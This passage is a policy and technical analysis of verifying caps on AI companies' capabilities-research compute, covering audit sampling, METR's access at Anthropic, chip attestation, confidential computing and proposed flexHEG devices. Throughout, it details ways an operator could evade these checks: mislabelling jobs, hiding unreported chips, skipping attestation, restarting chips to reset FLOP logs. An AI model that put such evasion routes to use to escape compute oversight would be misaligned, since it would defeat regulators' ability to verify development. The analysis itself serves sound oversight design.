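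Under one proposal, a new disclosure would appear every two weeks. It would explain the method, list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects recorded as outside capabilities research, which the company would pick at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of the computing recorded this way really belonged to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2%, the chance would be 45%, but it would rise quickly over several disclosures if the mislabelling continued. Someone would still have to recognise from a project's description that it was mislabelled.

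The fourth step is an outside audit, which Lifland divides into two tasks: confirming that the computing the auditor can see matches the published shares, and confirming that there is no other computing. The 19% share for serving customers is a good test case because customers leave records outside the research teams. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that share is 6.4 million chip-hours a fortnight. After checking that the log entries add up to this total, the auditor could take a random sample of them, weighted by chip-hours, and check each against the company's accounts to confirm that the customer exists and paid for about as many tokens from that model as the entry implies.

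The total also has to be physically plausible. The auditor could ask the company to run the same model on a few chips with typical requests and count the tokens. If each chip handles 200 tokens a second, 6.4 million chip-hours should produce about 4.6 trillion tokens. Suppose that customers' bills and the usage figures for free accounts come to only 3.6 trillion. More than a fifth of the chip-hours on that line are then unexplained, or about 4% of the whole site's. There may be an innocent reason, since a company needs enough chips for its busiest hour and many are little used at night. Hourly figures would help to check this, because idle chips would produce a surplus that appears every night, while a surplus that stays the same around the clock is more likely to be another job.

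The auditor would check the 2% that feeds into training by working backwards from the datasets listed in the research entries. If a dataset contains customers' conversations that no inference entry marks as reused, the company has understated its capabilities share.

This test has two weak points. For customers with zero-data-retention contracts, the auditor has token counts but no text, so it cannot tell what the model was doing. A paying customer may also be a start-up that uses the company's model for AI research and passes the results back to the company. That computing would be recorded as customer use rather than AI research, even though every entry for the customer was accurate.

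### The expected errors and the estimate of 6%

Dean and Larsen mark seven possible attacks on their diagram of the process. Five affect the stage between the chips and the database, where a job can go missing from the log or be logged with false details. The other two, misclassifying capabilities work and doing the computing elsewhere, affect the stage between the database and the published figures. Lifland gives two examples of computing elsewhere: a company could use another company's public model for its own research, or secretly bring in research that outsiders had done with the company's model.

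Misclassification and outside computing particularly worry Dean and Larsen because neither requires anyone to lie. Staff with a target tend to find ways to meet it on paper, for instance by describing a project in terms of its safety benefits or buying a service instead of running the job themselves. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company did neither. They also see a risk that executives lie, or that a group inside the company conspires without the leadership's knowledge.

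They think false disclosures should have legal consequences. They would first make the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then move it as soon as possible to a document that carries real liability, such as a company's financial reports. A chief executive and board who could be liable for the figures would probably order thorough checks of their own, which would help against a rogue team but not against a dishonest board.

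Even so, Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. With no cap, a company gains little by misreporting how it divides its chips. Under a 15% cap, a company at 66% would have to give up more than three-quarters of its capabilities computing, and could regain some of it by relabelling chip-hours. The company would also run the logging software and do the first sorting itself. An auditor with only the database could find false entries but not jobs that were never logged.

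Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This is a forecast about a system that companies have yet to build, so it is much less certain than an error rate measured in trials. How much computing a company could hide also depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15% for capabilities could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows but still less than a third of the original 66%. If it means 6% of the capabilities line, the true figure would be at most about 16%.

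The first reading is the safer one to plan for. Under it, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them, which could do nearly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. An audit with that margin could confirm that a company had moved most of its computing out of capabilities research, but could not rule out a single forbidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

To reduce the error, an auditor needs evidence that the company does not produce itself. The log has to match the total given by the chip counts and purchase records in the previous section. Cloud providers' invoices can reveal rented chips that the company left out, and equipment that the auditor controls can record network traffic or power use independently of the company's software. Work that a company gets done on someone else's chips is harder to find because it appears in none of these records. The auditor would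 have to look for payments to outside research groups and for ideas used in the company's models that have no corresponding experiments in the log.

### The access that auditors have now

Existing and planned audits of AI companies are mainly about safety, and a company can be audited without opening its records of chip use. Illinois's SB 315, the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The requirement applies to the developer, who may rent chips from several cloud providers, so an audit would cover the data centre's records only if the auditor's terms of reference included them.

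SB 27, a Californian bill introduced by Senator Josh Becker on 8 December 2026, would bring the law much closer to VCAD. From April 2027 it would cap the share of computing that the largest developers may use for frontier research and development, at a percentage still to be decided. It would also require them to publish their compute allocations. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors on it, strongly support the bill but call its verification too weak and too slow. Developers would not need independent verification of their reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator could not audit them before then.

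The bill would also let each developer choose how to measure its computing. Lifland and colleagues point out that a developer with many types of chip could choose the method, and the assignment of jobs to chips, that gave the lowest share for research. They are most concerned that the cap and the bill's waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller models.

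In 2026, the policy researcher Miles Brundage and others proposed the AI Assurance Levels, a way to grade audits that is not legally binding. The levels range from a time-limited review to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The basic version of VCAD would fall well short of the top level because the auditor depends on logs that the company writes. To reach that level, an auditor would need an independent way to confirm that the logs are complete.

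Anthropic offers the closest access of any company discussed here. The outside evaluators that Amodei promised in September are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work under this arrangement. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

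Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says that it cannot publish some information, such as details of compute and training, for commercial reasons, and that it therefore shows this material to evaluators, who report their conclusions. VCAD would require a company to publish some of that information every two weeks. Percentages reveal less than totals, but a rival who saw the capabilities share jump could still guess that a large training run had begun.

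The first major result of this access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

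METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave a figure of 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even with this much access, the evaluators had ambiguous evidence, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very unsure how to interpret it.

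Readers outside the company can see much less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

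METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

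Of these arrangements, METR's is the only one under which outsiders are known to have seen a frontier company's internal figures on computing. They used the figures to estimate a rate of progress, which does not require accounting for every chip-hour. The same evaluators could probably do the first half of a VCAD audit fairly soon, since they already have access to internal tools and can ask researchers what a job was for. For the second half, they would need to enter the data centres, including those owned by cloud providers, and compare the logs with the machines.

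## Security features already on AI chips

An auditor checking a company's log against its machines can get some of the evidence from the chips. Current data-centre chips support attestation, so they can sign statements about their identity and firmware. Many also support confidential computing, in which a program runs in a protected area that even the site's owner cannot read. Manufacturers developed both features for cloud customers who do not want the provider to see their data or models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that audits could use them too, perhaps with changes only to firmware and drivers.

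### From a secret key to a signed report

Nvidia burns a private signing key into each chip at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the server around it. The owner can therefore request a signature from the chip but cannot copy the key. A certificate links the key to Nvidia, so an auditor can check that a signature came from an Nvidia chip.

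Each time the chip starts, it loads its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. A function called secure boot lets it run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The chip also measures what it loads, usually by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. For example, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes one hash of the hardware configuration and first replaceable piece of firmware on Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor, and another of the firmware that runs afterwards. On AI chips, Nvidia also measures some settings that can change while the chip is working. The auditor needs these measurements as well as secure boot because an old firmware version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature.

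To get a report, the auditor sends the chip a fresh random number, as in a location check, and the chip signs it together with its measurements. The auditor checks the signature against the certificate, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked it, and looks for the random number in the report, which rules out an old one. Finally, the auditor compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces for each version of its drivers and firmware. Anyone can look up these values on a public service, according to a page from the internet standards body IETF.

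Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything the check can establish, including the chip's model and unique number, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot was on and whether debugging functions were off. The unique number can help with an inventory, but nothing on the list identifies the program or AI model the chip is running.

### Running a program that the site's owner cannot read

To find out which program is running, the auditor also needs a report from the server's ordinary processor, or CPU. Recent Intel and AMD CPUs can run a confidential virtual machine, which is a self-contained computer simulated in software. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the rest of the server does not have. At launch, the CPU hashes the software it loads into the virtual machine and puts the hash in a signed report. The auditor can compare this hash with that of software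 it has already examined.

The protected area has to include the AI chips, because they do most of the computation. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the process. The operator first switches the chips into protected mode. The driver inside the virtual machine then sets up an encryption key with each chip to encrypt data travelling between the CPU and the chip. Programs can start once the chip has passed attestation, and the system clears the chip's state before the virtual machine shuts down.

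An operator can skip the attestation step. The driver blocks work until someone sets a "ready" flag, but a user can set it by hand, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025). A chip can therefore run in protected mode without anyone having seen an attestation report, so an auditor should ask for the reports and not accept the operator's word that protection is on.

Protected mode also hides some information from the auditor. Chips have performance counters that record how hard their parts are working. Nvidia disables these in protected mode because they could reveal what a customer is computing, and limits the remote-management system to basic data on the chip's health. An auditor who wants to know how much computing took place must build the measurement into the program or use equipment outside the chip.

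### Limits on scale and the cost in speed

The number of chips that one protected area can cover depends on their generation. With Hopper chips such as the H100, it can cover one chip or all eight in a server, but traffic between the eight chips is unencrypted. Blackwell chips encrypt that traffic, again for up to eight chips. The latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection across a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs, according to Nvidia, and is now in full production. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool reportedly uses attestation only on generations newer than Hopper, although the H100 can sign reports in protected mode.

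An operator cannot protect only some of the chips in a server. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* says that commercial use in production requires a licence, while research and proof-of-concept work is free. A trial audit might qualify for free use, but a permanent audit system probably would not.

On Hopper and Blackwell systems, protected mode also slows the traffic between servers, which a frontier training run depends on. Network cards normally copy data straight into an AI chip's memory. Protected mode blocks this, so the data must go through the CPU's memory first. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the encrypted path between the CPU and the chip, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit network card can carry. They did not test jobs that span several servers, so their results do not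 show how much slower a large training run would be. A newer standard for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines could allow direct copying once both the chips and the network cards support it. The Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) announced a talk in June on the company's own multi-server solution for Vera Rubin.

Protection slows a single server only modestly if the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200s. Serving a large model was 1–3% slower with the necessary software patches and 30–40% slower without them. Training took 10–13% longer, and 24% longer in one test that used lower-precision numbers. In Nvidia's own tests of a model on the newer B300, throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%. Both companies have an interest in reporting low figures, but their results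 for inference are fairly close. Asad and Grunseid traced almost all the slowdown to moving data and launching work on the chips, and found that the arithmetic itself was unaffected.

If training slowed by the usual amount at a site with 100,000 chips, the operator would lose the work of about 10,000 chips, worth $400 million at $40,000 each. An operator serving customers from a site of the same size would lose the work of only 1,000–3,000 chips, so it would have less reason to object.

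### Proving that a server runs only an approved model

An operator might want to prove that a server with eight B200s runs a regulator-approved model and nothing else. Nvidia has published a design that supplies most of the parts needed for this. It uses "confidential containers", which are packaged programs that run in protected virtual machines. An audit based on it could work as follows.

1. The auditor examines and signs the program that will serve the model. The program contains the hash of the approved weights and refuses to load any others. The auditor also examines the virtual machine's software, which accepts only the signed program, and records that software's hash.
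2. The operator starts the server with all eight chips in protected mode. The virtual machine downloads the program in encrypted form and checks its signature inside protected memory. A fixed policy stops the rest of the server from giving it unauthorised commands.
3. The program creates a new signing key in protected memory. The auditor sends a random number and gets back nine reports, one from the CPU and one from each AI chip. The CPU's report includes the public half of the new key, so the auditor can recognise later messages from the program.
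4. A key server checks the same evidence and releases the key to the encrypted weights. The program decrypts the weights, checks their hash and starts to answer requests.

The key server is a central safeguard in Nvidia's design because the design is meant for a company that installs its model on the premises of a customer it does not trust. But an operator that serves its own model already has the weights and could run them anywhere. The auditor therefore learns very little from the release of the key, and so has to receive the reports directly.

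If all nine reports pass, the auditor knows that eight genuine chips with authentic firmware were in protected mode and that the server had started the agreed software. The auditor can conclude from the code that this software could load only the approved weights. The operator cannot read or alter the program from elsewhere on the server while it runs. This is strong evidence that the server complies with a rule allowing only approved models. It would also be evidence of compliance with an inference-only rule if the program contained no training code.

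The auditor still has to know that the reports all came from parts of the same machine. Nertney and Gilson consider this a problem the industry has yet to solve, because a genuine component elsewhere might stand in for the one under audit.

The conclusion also depends on how carefully the program was written. Nvidia warns that settings from the site's management software can be manipulated unless they are sealed. If the program took the hash of the approved weights from an unsealed setting, the operator could swap the model without changing the program's own hash. Confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the program either, and an operator might know of one that the auditor had missed.

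Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so an operator could pass the check, then shut down the virtual machine and use the chips for something else overnight. The signing key from step 3 helps to expose this if the program keeps it only in protected memory, because shutting down the virtual machine then destroys the key. The auditor could have the program sign a message every minute and require the operator to explain any gap.

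Chips that never report are a larger gap. Suppose 97,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s produce good reports. The other 3,000 may be under repair or in storage, but they may also be working in ordinary mode, since Nvidia's design allows protected and ordinary servers in the same cluster. In 90 days they could do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The auditor knows about these chips only from the inventory, and the reports would not reveal a chip that was missing from the inventory too.

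Attestation reports also don't show what an approved program does with its inputs. The reports would look the same whether or not the model was writing training data for the operator's next model, so attestation does little to support a cap on research.

Research clusters are harder to cover because researchers constantly run new code, and an auditor cannot examine every script in advance. The auditor could approve a general program that runs any code the researchers supply, but the hash would then identify only the general program. That program could log each script, but an operator might disguise what a script does. Baker and colleagues list identifying code, models and data despite such disguises as an unsolved problem.

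### Trust in the chip maker

Every check in the example relies on something from Nvidia or the CPU's maker. Nvidia installs the chip's key, provides the certificate, writes the firmware and publishes the reference values. Anyone who controlled Nvidia's signing keys could approve altered firmware, publish matching reference values and pass all the auditor's checks on the chip. The auditor must therefore trust Nvidia to be honest and to keep those keys from being stolen. To rely on the CPU's report, the auditor must trust Intel or AMD in the same way. For servers with Intel processors, Intel describes two independent checking services, one for the CPU and one for the AI chips.

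The checks can also give Nvidia information about the audit. Nvidia's reference-value service collects its users' internet addresses and their chips' unique identities, so an auditor who used it for 100,000 chips could give Nvidia a fairly complete inventory of the site. An auditor with its own copy of the reference values would disclose less, but would still need to find out whether Nvidia had revoked any certificates.

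A US regulator could probably accept this dependence on Nvidia, because the company is subject to American law and would risk its whole business if it forged a report to benefit one customer.

Even if a regulator trusts Nvidia, the operator's control of the building is a problem, because researchers with physical access to the machines have broken protections of this kind. Nvidia says that confidential computing is not meant to stop most physical attacks, and that servers should be in physically secure data centres. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the protections cover basic physical attacks, such as a device that records the traffic on a cable, but not sophisticated ones.

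That is reasonable advice for a bank that rents chips from a cloud provider, but in an audit the suspected party owns the building and employs the guards, so the auditor would need its own seals and cameras on the racks. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining attestation for the whole data centre with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check. He describes today's attestation technologies as a patchwork, and argues that governments cannot require them or make agreements about them without precise standards.

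A rival state has much stronger reasons to refuse. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, including Nvidia for design and TSMC for manufacture, dominate the supply of AI chips, and that most of them are in countries allied with the United States. If China audited an American data centre, it would have to accept an American company's signature as evidence of American compliance. The US government might be able to order the company to sign something false, and the checks would not reveal it. If the site were in China, the Chinese government might worry that hidden functions in the chips or their firmware would leak its secrets. American auditors would have similar doubts about attestation from Chinese chips.

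Baker and colleagues consider untrusted suppliers a severe challenge for chip-based verification. They call for heavily vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and for a way to scan a chip and check that its layout matches the published design. Manufacturers would then have to adopt those designs in their leading AI chips, and operators might have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough.

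## Proposed chip features for metering and enforcing rules

Features on today's chips can help an auditor confirm which program a server started, but they cannot stop a forbidden job or give a trustworthy figure for how much computing went into a model. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed additions that would do one or both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Most of the additions discussed here are either "speculative" or "requires R&D", which means technically plausible but without a working prototype.

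### Compute meters, link limits and expiring licences

A compute meter counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory use and traffic on its links, so the cheapest meter to build would sign and report those readings. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a dishonest operator, because the counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

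Another design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Every block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ansari doubts that so few transistors leave room for defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

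A meter on one chip is also of little use for checking a training cap, because the cap applies to a model rather than a chip. An H100 that runs for 90 days at the usual rate does about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and its meter reading would be the same whether it had worked alone or as one of 32,000 chips on a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Link limits are meant to keep chips from forming clusters large enough for frontier training. In one proposal, chips could exchange data at full speed inside an authorised group, or "pod", but at less than 1 gigabyte a second outside it. By comparison, H100s in the same server exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second. Link limits are less effective against newer training methods, which need much less communication. If two pods trained copies of the 500-billion-weight model and were joined by a single link carrying 1 gigabyte a second, a full set of updates at two bytes per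 weight would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to cross. That would cripple ordinary training, in which chips swap updates constantly, but INTELLECT-1, a decentralised training run, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights this way, but it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training. Ansari rates link limits built into chips as speculative, and found no analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without restricting scientific computing.

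An expiring licence is a signed message that lets a chip work for a set time or number of operations. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. In RAND's "offline licensing" scheme, performance would fall to 1% of its normal level. Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee, is a commercial precedent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes making each renewal depend on evidence that the operator has kept to the rules.

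The length of the licence determines how much a cheating operator can do before it expires. With three-month licences, an operator with 32,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the licences it already held. Shorter licences would prevent this, but they are more trouble for the operator and make it more dependent on whoever issues them. A licence that limits time also needs a clock that the operator cannot change. If the licence limits the number of operations instead, the operator can save up its allowance by leaving chips idle.

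### The parts of a flexHEG device

The most ambitious proposal combines these functions in one device. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts an AI chip in a protected enclosure with a second, smaller processor that checks how the operator uses the chip. It is called flexible because the responsible parties could change the rules by software update after installation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) compares the device to a trusted third party that reports only whether the operator complied.

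The smaller chip is called the guarantee processor. It collects measurements, runs the checks and signs the results, so it could certify that a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact number or the code. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. It could then recalculate random samples of the larger chip's work, about 0.5% of the total, to check whether that chip did what the operator's software declared.

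Those checks depend on the guarantee processor receiving accurate data. The proposed solution is an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the AI chip. The auditor then does not have to trust the AI chip's own readings or understand its proprietary design. The interlock also encrypts what leaves the enclosure. Because the guarantee processors distribute the encryption keys, they have a record of which chips are working together.

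The closer the interlock is to the chip's arithmetic, the more data it must handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its memory would take computing power equal to 11% of the chip's own. The figure is about 3% for the fast links between chips and 0.5% for the slower connection to the wider network. They therefore favour the network card, which a third party could replace. But a network card handles only traffic between servers. In a rack like the NVL72, whose 72 chips have their own fast links, it would have to treat the whole rack as one unit or obtain readings from inside.

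The enclosure prevents the operator from bypassing the interlock or extracting the signing keys. A tamper-evident enclosure, like the seals on a rack, only shows that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one contains sensors, such as a fine mesh of conductors in the walls, and a battery to keep them running. If the sensors detect a breach, the device erases its keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

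Existing enclosures of this kind protect small cryptographic processors, whereas an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through the enclosure's walls. Repairs are also difficult because a technician who opens the enclosure to replace a part looks much like an attacker. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design and could hold spare chips, but a single breach would expose every chip inside.

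Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available now, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to attack thousands of chips one at a time, and that a flaw planted in the design or at the factory is the greater danger. On that view, the enclosure does not have to be impregnable, as long as an attack leaves traces an inspector can find.

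### Counting FLOP across many chips

Petrie and Aarne describe in detail how flexHEG devices could check a training cap, even if the operator labels training as customer service or splits one long run into several. Their method records all the work that could have influenced a piece of data.

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which clears its memory. The interlock gives the chip a new identifier and sets its count to zero.
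2. The count rises as the chip works. The figures could come from performance counters, from the code or from power use.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a log that lists every chip whose work could have affected the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are missing from its own log. If both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

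Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. With the log, A has one entry of 2,000 and one of 1,000, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Suppose chip C has done 4,000 FLOP on something else and then sends A a single number. A's total rises to 7,000, although hardly any of C's work matters to the result. The method therefore gives an upper limit on the computation behind a result, and an honest operator would want to clear its chips between jobs.

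The log stays small, at about 30 megabytes for a million chips. A record of every operation would be much harder to manage. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce 10 kilobytes a second, so 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte every second.

The weak point is data from outside the cluster, because an operator could save a half-trained model, restart the chips and load the model as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that either an auditor inspect a sample of the data and certify that people wrote it, or the interlock accept only data whose hash was recorded some months earlier. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP with a three-month delay, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten stages and at least 30 months. The devices would let in small amounts of unexplained data but keep a running total.

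Honest operators also restart from saved models, for example after a breakdown, and could do so under this scheme because exported data can carry a signed certificate with its log. Rule-makers would face a harder choice over whether a model's count should include the computing behind training data written by an earlier model. If it does, each new model inherits the computing of its predecessors, and after a few generations almost any frontier model would exceed a fixed cap. If it doesn't, an operator can use one model to pass on the results of a forbidden run to another.

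The count can also be too low because, as Petrie and Aarne note, it may miss work on messages that a chip never sends. If 100 chips each attempt a problem and only one passes its answer on as training data, the other 99 attempts do not appear in the log.

### Firmware, add-on and built-in versions

Engineers could put a guarantee processor into service in three ways. The times below count from the start of serious work.

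| Version | Security | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing parts | Limited by the chip's present protections, and hard for outsiders to check | No new parts, but the manufacturer has to write and sign the update | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Add-on, such as a new network card with an enclosure | Easier to detach from the chip or to feed false readings | New parts and labour for every server | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
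| Built into the chip or its circuit board | Hardest to alter, with the best access to data | A redesign of each type of chip | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier work |

As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators might accept a 1–2% increase in the cost of a data centre, or 5% if regulation required it. For 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, a 5% increase would be $200 million.

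Changing the leading chip designs to include the built-in version would take an estimated one to four years, and it would be a further 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips were no longer useful at the frontier. Ansari cites a slower forecast for on-chip metering, with 18 months to four years of development and then four years until enough chips have it, or 5.5 to 8 years altogether. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and the end of 2034 under the two forecasts. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030, but a built-in version would now come too late for nearly all of them.

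New circuits can't be added to chips that are already installed, so for those chips an auditor would have to rely on firmware, add-on parts, equipment outside the servers and inspections. The operator would have to install any new firmware, although attestation would reveal an old version. Undeclared chips would get neither firmware updates nor add-on parts.

The older chips would also remain numerous for some time. Petrie and Aarne's estimate is based on the research group Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, chips from before the change would still provide about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. In a country with the equivalent of 2 million H100s, 4% is the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, which could do 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore still require a register of the old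 chips and some other way to check how they were being used.

### What developers have built

An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), forecast "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 if funders backed a consolidated research effort. It also set the standard that nobody should be able to bypass the checks, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without making the chip permanently useless.

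Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million from three philanthropic funders. Amodo Design was to receive $1.2 million, two projects at Earendil $1.3 million and TamperSec $461,000, with most of the rest for university groups. The total is below the $10–100 million that Petrie and Aarne think a major effort would need. IFP has proposed a three-year programme costing about $30 million. It would end with a mature prototype working in realistic conditions and leave production to industry.

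Developers have demonstrated some of the components. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong. Another team says in a PL Network directory that it has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere of tamper-proof hardware that can enforce policies.

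*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes one team's tests of a way to destroy a graphics chip when someone tampers with it. Four of the eight arrangements destroyed the chip. The tests did not include the sensors needed to detect an attack, and the team still had to develop a version that was safe to ship and handle.

This falls well short of what the memo forecast. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a complete device, which would combine a guarantee processor, an interlock and an enclosure on a current AI chip, and survive a red team. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEG as having no working prototype.

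### Features that report and features that can stop a chip

A feature that only reports gives the auditor a signed statement. The operator can withhold it, but the auditor will notice. A feature that can stop a chip works even against the operator's will, so it gives power to whoever controls it.

| Feature | Reports on use | Can stop or restrict a chip | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute meter | Yes | Only if tied to an allowance | Requires R&D |
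| Link limit on the chip | No | Restricts its connections | Speculative |
| Licence enforced by hardware | Not by itself | Yes, when it expires | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling | No | Yes | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| flexHEG | Yes | Optional | Requires R&D |

Guarantees about future use need stronger protection than reports. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for reports, because the risk of later discovery deters the operator from tampering. A guarantee needs an enclosure that disables the chip before tampering succeeds, since an operator willing to break an agreement openly no longer cares about leaving traces.

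An audit needs only chip features that report information, not ones that stop chips from working. Petrie and colleagues want the option to stop chips for cases where punishment does not deter, such as a terrorist group or a state strong enough to resist penalties. Even a device that can do this cannot detect the purpose of the work, which is also a problem for a cap on research. For example, it cannot distinguish a user who searches a computer system for security flaws to repair them from one who wants to exploit them.

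### Back doors, keys and lost sales

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden function that lets an outsider read data or take control. The regulator published no evidence of one, but pointed to calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips.

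Nvidia denied the allegation. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no back doors or kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. He contrasted such features with optional software that the user controls. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds outside the United States weakens that contrast, because the software is not optional for those customers. However, a tool that locates a chip is still very different from a kill switch.

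The designers of flexHEG take the fear of back doors seriously. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Like Baker and colleagues, they want an open design that inspectors can compare with scans of randomly chosen chips.

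If that is not enough, rival states could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. They could also each supply a guarantee processor and have the device lock unless the processors' outputs match. One side's enclosure would sit inside the other's. Each side would then have to trust only its own parts. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. A fault in either side's processor could also lock the device.

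These measures address the worry about the guarantee processor well, since it can be small and simple. They work less well for the enclosure, because physical security is less mature than cryptography and nobody can prove an enclosure's design correct. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a shared processor by putting network taps on the cables outside.

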